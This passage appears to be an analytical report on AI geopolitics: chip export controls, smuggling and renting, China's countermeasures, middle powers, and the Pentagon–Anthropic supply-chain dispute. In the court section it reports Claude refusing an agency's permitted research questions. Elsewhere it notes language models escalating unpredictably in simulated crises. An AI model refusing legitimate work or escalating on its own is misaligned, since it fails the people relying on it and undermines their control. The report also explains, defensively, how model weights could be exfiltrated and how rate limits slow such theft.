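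Finally, the rule repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled exports of some models' parameters. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, so the repeal changes little in practice. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new threshold is stricter in one respect, because the old regime let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence.

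### Who wrote it, and is it legal?

The bureau's announcement says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Agencies seldom attribute their own rules to others like this. WilmerHale, a law firm, takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed the rule through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

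Export law covers goods, software and technology, but renting out computing power is a service. The bureau used to say that its regulations did not cover such a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over cloud computing, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the bureau has the power to impose every part of the rule.

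The bureau gets around this by regulating the hardware. A chip that was subject to American law when it left the factory remains so, and the rule counts a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer", which has always needed permission. That argument looks solid for chips sold from now on, but it is weaker for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers, because the rule requires them to get a licence without specifying which prohibition they would otherwise break. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's claims about past deals "contestable".

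Enforcement may be as difficult as the law. The bureau has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware, and it now has to assess the customer lists of data centres worldwide.

### What Washington licensed and what arrived

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to publish those for AI chips. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved chips were H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. The approved total is more than four times the number the department thought Huawei could make in 2025.

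Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military, and together they received 31% of the chips approved. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements. The rule requires independent testing in the United States and caps shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

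Far fewer chips reached China. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a Commerce official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, testified to "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries then picked up, and several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, a source told Reuters.

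On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She did not say why it had stopped or whether it would resume.

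These statements are consistent. The Commerce Department's approvals allow sales but don't require companies to make them. Kessler was describing exports up to mid-July, and Kress's sales came almost entirely after that. At about $27,000 a chip, the price Forkast gave in July, $2.4 billion would buy at most 89,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia also remains in the Chinese market with other products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

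Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). That number does not fit Nvidia's sales figures, because at the same price the chips would be worth some $16 billion, several times what Nvidia says it sold. They are also very unlikely to have arrived before mid-July, because Kessler's "very small quantity" included Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia may not yet have booked the chips as sales, or the sources may have been wrong. The safest estimate is that tens of thousands of licensed H200s have reached the mainland.

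### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers do get banned chips into China, though nobody knows how many, and buyers pay a great deal for them. Prices give some idea of how hard the chips are to buy. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, one of Reuters' sources said. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China, were on offer for over 20 million yuan.

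Reuters also reviewed more than 150 Chinese documents, such as purchase notices and building contracts, and found projects worth over $3 billion that rely on controlled Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. That sum includes construction and power costs, and some of the projects were still only planned. Another study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports. This is limited evidence of smuggling, since a model trained on Blackwell chips rented in Malaysia would presumably contain the same patterns.

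The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department has investigated it over possible chip smuggling, according to New York Times reporting cited in Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry says it is checking whether chips imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary went elsewhere. The Times also reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, had been working for China. She had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who shares her surname but is not related to her. He admitted being unfaithful to his wife and resigned on 12 November.

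The spying and smuggling remain allegations. On the day Jensen Huang resigned, the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not established that Alice Huang was a spy. NPR could not independently confirm the reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal*, 2026). China and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing, and nobody had been charged by the day he resigned, according to The Indian Express (*What’s next for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, and who could replace him?*, 2026).

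Renting probably supplied more computing power than smuggling, and much of it was legal, or at least not clearly prohibited. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Both could be right, since the bank's figure roughly indicates how much hardware foreign data centres would have bought to serve Chinese clients. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

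### How China has answered

Beijing has responded to the controls partly by refusing to buy American chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. When Washington began licensing the H200, Beijing held back most imports. The Information reported that in July 2026 officials told companies they could buy a limited number to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese processors for running models. This division makes sense because training needs thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks, while a slower domestic chip can answer users' questions well enough.

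China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machinery. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines. In October it added five more and claimed authority over goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce, under which China suspended the October measures and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

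That exchange is good evidence that China can retaliate effectively against chip controls. But each cut-off gives other countries a reason to open their own mines and refineries, which limits the threat. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted but didn't name any, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

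### Have the controls worked?

The main evidence that chip controls have slowed China is that it has far less computing power than the United States. Chinese companies also pay triple for old servers and rent computing power abroad, which they would not do if domestic chips met their needs. However, prices have risen partly because Beijing blocked the supply of licensed chips and because demand for AI has grown everywhere.

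The controls' effect on China's best models is much harder to see. If the controls had worked as their supporters hoped, China's lag should have grown as its older chips wore out, but it has stayed at around seven months on average. China might have caught up without the controls, but the steady lag suggests that copying, renting and smuggling have made up for some of the shortage. The shortage probably limits how widely Chinese companies can deploy their models more than it limits how good their best models are.

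David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued for selling Nvidia chips to China. He said in January 2025 that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". On this view, controls give Huawei a captive market, while exports of the H200 keep Chinese developers used to Nvidia's software and deprive Huawei of the money it needs to improve. In Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea that such exports would keep China dependent "a delusion".

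Events since then have mostly supported Baker. Washington offered H200s, and Beijing turned most of them away to protect its own chip makers. Huawei is also limited more by production than by demand, and as long as that is true, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, but they made domestic substitutes a commercial necessity for companies that would rather have bought from Nvidia. Huawei responded with its CloudMatrix 384 system, which White House officials concluded in 2025 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, according to a press report quoted by the House Select Committee on China (2025). The Huawei system needs 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. China has enough electricity to tolerate this, but it is a serious drawback when chips are scarce.

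The evidence therefore favours the controls in the short run, especially those on chip-making equipment, which limit how quickly China can replace the chips it cannot buy. Over ten years they look less attractive, because American pressure may help China build its own chip industry. That risk is worth accepting if one expects AI to settle the balance of power by 2030, but it is more worrying if one expects a long commercial contest.

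## What part do other states play?

American chip controls work only because companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make things that China cannot quickly replace. Writers on AI often call such countries middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the term has no settled definition, but here it means advanced economies other than the United States and China.

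States that cannot match the two leaders can still influence them by controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain, by providing money, energy and sites for data centres, or by setting the rules for entering a large market. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) suggests that some may also be able to mediate.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan has the strongest chokepoint because TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, so the US government wants more of the chip factories in the United States.

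In January 2026 Washington agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. Hunnicutt reported in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Lutnick said companies that did not build there would probably face a 100% tariff.

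The deal's import quotas explain the 40%. Once its American factories are running, a company can import 1.5 times their output without paying the extra chip tariff. Suppose it makes a share *s* of its chips in the United States and ships all the rest there from Taiwan. It avoids the tariff completely if

$$1.5s \geq 1 - s, \quad \text{so} \quad s \geq 0.4$$

The United States promised Taiwan the best available treatment under any future chip tariff. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, denied that the deal meant relocating the industry, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (2026). But the pressure to invest continued, and in July TSMC raised its American commitment from $165 billion to $265 billion, for a total of 12 facilities, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional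 $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

Many Taiwanese worry that Americans will have less reason to defend the island once the United States can make its own chips, though that still looks distant. Before the July increase, TSMC expected to have 30% of its most advanced capacity in the United States by the early 2030s. The Financial Times put that at only about 10% of TSMC's current total capacity.

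South Korea's two makers of fast memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, also run large factories in China that depend on American equipment. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department withdrew the companies' standing permission to send such equipment there. It later issued one-year permits, so the companies now need Washington's approval every year.

### The Netherlands and the MATCH Act

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked the first sale of one to China in 2019. In 2023 it also restricted exports of the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type.

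Chinese chip makers responded by buying as many of the remaining DUV machines as they could. They now have at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. They can make AI chips for Huawei on these machines by exposing each silicon wafer several times, but only about 40% of the chips work, compared with the usual 80%.

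The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would end most of this trade. It would give allies 150 days to ban sales to China of a long list of equipment, including all immersion DUV machines, which print the finest patterns after extreme ultraviolet machines. Allies would also have to stop their companies from servicing machines in the Chinese factories the bill covers. The US government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After that it would impose the controls itself on any machine with "more than zero percent" American content. ASML could hardly avoid this, because the light sources in its machines come from its subsidiary in San Diego. The ban on sales would not apply to existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies such as Samsung.

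ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects a full ban on servicing to cut its revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would be more than €4.5 billion, based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. Most estimates put ASML's service revenue in China at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure presumably also includes lost machine sales.

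Beijing is also applying pressure, with decrees adopted this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If the MATCH Act passes, ASML may have to break either American or Chinese law.

The bill's supporters argue that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway. Opponents reply that a ban would speed this up by giving Chinese toolmakers a captive market. Those toolmakers' share of sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year. Both arguments have some force. The ban on servicing would probably hurt China more than the ban on sales. Two big Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but at factories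 that lose ASML's engineers, the share of chips that work would fall within 12 to 18 months.

The Dutch have won European support but not an exemption. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would not say whether he would use ASML's position as leverage. He could threaten to withhold machines from American chip makers, but if he did so, ASML would lose customers and perhaps its American parts. In early December Congress was still deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

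### Money, energy and sites

The United Arab Emirates has cheap energy, empty land and very large state investment funds, though it controls no chokepoint. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would power 2.5 million chips. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the state, would build the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate the first gigawatt.

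The Emirates gained access to chips that the Biden administration had rationed, and American companies gained a site where they did not have to wait years for power. To win access to the chips, the Emirates had promised two months earlier to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. G42 had already sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems to satisfy American officials.

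Even so, Washington released the chips slowly. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the two sides were discussing up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy up to 35,000 each. Malaysia has attracted data centres with cheap land and power next to Singapore, but it too depends on American licences for chips.

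Host countries also take on a military risk. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as a direct way to weaken a rival's AI capacity, and Abu Dhabi is within easy range of Iran.

### Rules for a large market

The European Union has few frontier developers but 450 million consumers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that sell general-purpose models there to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

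The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, so the EU obtained safety commitments from leading American developers without building a frontier model of its own. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The US government objected to European technology rules in general. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that regulated or taxed American technology companies with extra tariffs and restrictions on chip exports. The EU buys most of its AI chips from American companies, so the threat is hard to ignore. In November the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure was probably only part of the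 reason.

The EU's influence over an AI company depends on how much the company wants to sell there. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. A government that believes it is racing for a decisive strategic advantage is very unlikely to slow down to keep European customers.

### Sovereign AI

Many governments want AI that foreigners cannot switch off. *AI Sovereignty* defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Their fear of being cut off is reasonable. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

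The cost depends on how much of the supply chain a country wants to own. Training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 takes 16,000 chips about 70 days:

$$16{,}000 \times 70 \times 24 \approx 27 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that comes to $54 million to $81 million. Buying the chips at about $30,000 each would cost $480 million, and buildings, power, salaries and failed experiments would add much more. The European Commission's plan for "AI gigafactories", announced in February 2025, sets aside €20 billion for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Europe would still depend on other countries for the chips.

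A smaller national model is much cheaper. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Apertus is useful for research and for languages such as Romansh, but it is much less capable than the leading models.

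A national model that runs on domestic machines keeps sensitive data under local law and still works if a foreign supplier withdraws. Building it also trains engineers who can judge what foreign companies are selling. It does not guarantee access to the next generation of chips, and it falls behind the frontier unless the government pays for a new model every year or so.

A sovereign model may not be fully national. In January 2026 South Korea dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its sovereign model competition because its entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. For many governments, the best-value option is probably to download a good open-weight model, test it carefully and run it on computers they control. That protects them from being cut off, at a small fraction of the cost of building their own model, although they still depend on foreign developers for better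 models later.

### Russia

Russia's status as a great power rests on its roughly 5,500 nuclear warheads, slightly more than the United States has and about nine times as many as China has. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has not come close to leading. Sberbank and Yandex make competent Russian-language models, but sanctions restrict Russia's access to advanced chips, its own chip factories are decades behind TSMC's, and many programmers left after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

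Russian drones also depend on foreign electronics. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet attack drones use small Nvidia computers to recognise targets. It also cites an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

Russia still matters to the contest between the United States and China. A country seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have to neutralise Russia's nuclear weapons as well as its main rival's. Russia can also offer China recent experience of a large war, which China's own armed forces lack.

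### Could smaller wars speed up the main competition?

Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars outside the direct rivalry between great powers could speed up that rivalry by demonstrating new weapons. They include the war in Ukraine, where a great power is fighting a smaller one. In their account, armies at war develop AI-enabled weapons quickly, and the weapons and lessons spread. Rival great powers then see what works and race to match it, which could make war between them more likely.

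The evidence for the first step is strong. Both sides in Ukraine have used AI to find targets and keep drones flying towards them when the enemy jams the radio link. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in 2024 that the country's Avengers system was spotting about 12,000 Russian targets a week. That is an official wartime claim, and it covers targets spotted, not targets hit. Nobody had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms, but Kempkey and colleagues report that the war has cut development times from years to months.

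Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield experience, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. The United States has also learned from an enemy's weapon, basing its own, called LUCAS, on a captured Iranian Shahed drone.

The second step is much less certain. Kempkey and colleagues represent the risk of great-power war as

$$P = I \times c \times e$$

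where *c* is the normal rate of crises between great powers, *e* is the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and *I* measures how much smaller wars add to the danger. If, purely for illustration, there were one crisis every ten years and 5% of crises led to war, the annual risk would be 0.5%. Raising *I* from 1 to 1.2 would increase it to 0.6%. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate *I*. They think it is likely to rise, but that the effect on the risk of war may be modest.

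They give three reasons for doubt. First, the war in Ukraine may show that cheap drones help defenders, since massed tank attacks have become extremely expensive, and starting a war is less attractive when defenders have the advantage. Second, military spending on AI may be growing too slowly to count as an arms race. Third, arms races don't reliably cause wars, although they are more dangerous between existing rivals such as the United States and China.

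The war in Ukraine is also limited as evidence about frontier AI, because the technology is different. A Lancet drone's target recognition runs on a computer small enough to fit on board, while a frontier model needs a data centre. The war has given armed forces good reason to buy drones, jammers and small chips, but much less reason to race to build AGI.

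## How do security agencies shape the development of AI?

Armed forces and intelligence services fund only a small part of frontier AI development. They influence it mostly through rules about who may do classified work, what companies must keep secret and which suppliers are too risky to use. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use.

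### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The idea comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, usually the state. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the authorities can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or punishment without a hearing. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real.

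In the United States, commissions, company executives and presidents have declared AI a matter of national survival, and their audience includes Congress and the courts. Congress has accepted only some of these claims. In 2018, for example, after warnings about Huawei and the Russian software company Kaspersky, it gave agencies new powers to exclude risky suppliers. The Pentagon used those powers against Anthropic less than eight years later. But Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. Officials can also act without Congress. The November 2026 chip rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council directed, took effect before the public could comment.

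In China, the Party leadership and its regulators declare security threats mostly to officials and company managers, who cannot openly reject the claim. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied there were any, but officials then pressed Chinese companies to avoid the chips. The companies complied in public, but many went on renting or smuggling other Nvidia chips, which suggests they did not find the warning very convincing.

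### The levers

Security agencies shape AI most directly through procurement. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that wants these contracts must therefore remove its own restrictions on lawful uses.

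Agencies also decide who sees classified material. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted before it received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, and a competitor without one cannot do the same work. Testing gives agencies access to companies' models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for the National Security Agency (NSA) to run voluntary tests of models before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

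Secrecy rules can stop researchers from publishing. In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on a cipher device, and withdrew it after protests. The law behind the order could also cover AI methods, though companies rarely patent their most valuable ones. China restricts researchers' travel as well as their publications. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2025 the Chinese authorities advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

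Investment screening keeps money and expertise from a rival. Since 2 January 2025, US Treasury rules have prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took roughly that many.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president emergency powers to direct production by private industry. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests, a requirement President Donald Trump cancelled in January 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

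Agencies can also use intelligence about rivals to influence policy. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get banned chips through shell companies. The official gave no public evidence. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, and the agencies choose which ones to release.

### Stealing a model

A model's parameters, or weights, are easy to copy once a thief has access to them. At two bytes each, the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model fill 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the copy would take

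$$\frac{810 \times 8}{1} = 6{,}480 \text{ seconds} \approx 1.8 \text{ hours}$$

One defence against the theft of model weights is to limit how quickly data can leave the machines that hold them. Cutting the transfer speed to a hundredth would lengthen a 1.8-hour copy to seven and a half days, long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and set out five levels of security. The highest level should withstand the best-funded operations of the most capable states, but RAND doubted that companies could reach it without help from security agencies. The NSA had opened a centre for AI security in 2023.

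In the best-known espionage case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres, rather than model weights, for the benefit of Chinese firms. The best-documented leaks of weights came from people who had legitimate access. Someone posted Meta's first Llama model online in March 2023, and a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. These cases are weak evidence of how often states steal models, because a foreign intelligence service would not announce a success and the victim might never discover the theft.

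Rivals can also learn from a model by training on its answers, even if its weights are well protected. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Claude Gov, the version for security work, had looser terms of use than the commercial version and could be used for offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic always prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

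In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to work for him.

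Amodei refused. Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

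Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and language models have escalated unpredictably in simulated crises. It also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's argument was about control. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that a supplier was a risk if weapons makers could not use its software. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits in the court record. He may have meant the stricter terms for commercial customers, which many contractors use.

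Joel Thayer makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. His worry is reasonable. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, which a commander under attack could hardly do. This is a reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works for the military.

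### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had used two laws, and that it challenged them in separate courts. The first law, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had broken this law and the Constitution. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first.

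The government offered little evidence. It based its whole rationale on a four-page memorandum from Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. In court the government dropped the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's total ban. They said the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* from the law firm Wiley.

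The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. The judges accepted that the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure but called the error harmless. They also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

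Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law required malicious intent, as the older law does.

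The two courts were also judging different technical risks. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts or switch the model off. But a refusal that comes from training could happen in the middle of an operation whatever the contract allows, and the appeals court was right that this could be dangerous. However, the refusals Steptoe mentions appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it, and Michael's memorandum did not explain why those tests were not enough. The majority could uphold the designation mainly because it asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and deferred to him on security.

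In securitisation terms, Hegseth made the same claim of a threat to two audiences, and only one accepted it. The appeals court had been cautious in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict" (the war with Iran), according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former security officials supported Anthropic, warning that companies would stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal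 AI Procurement*). The America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

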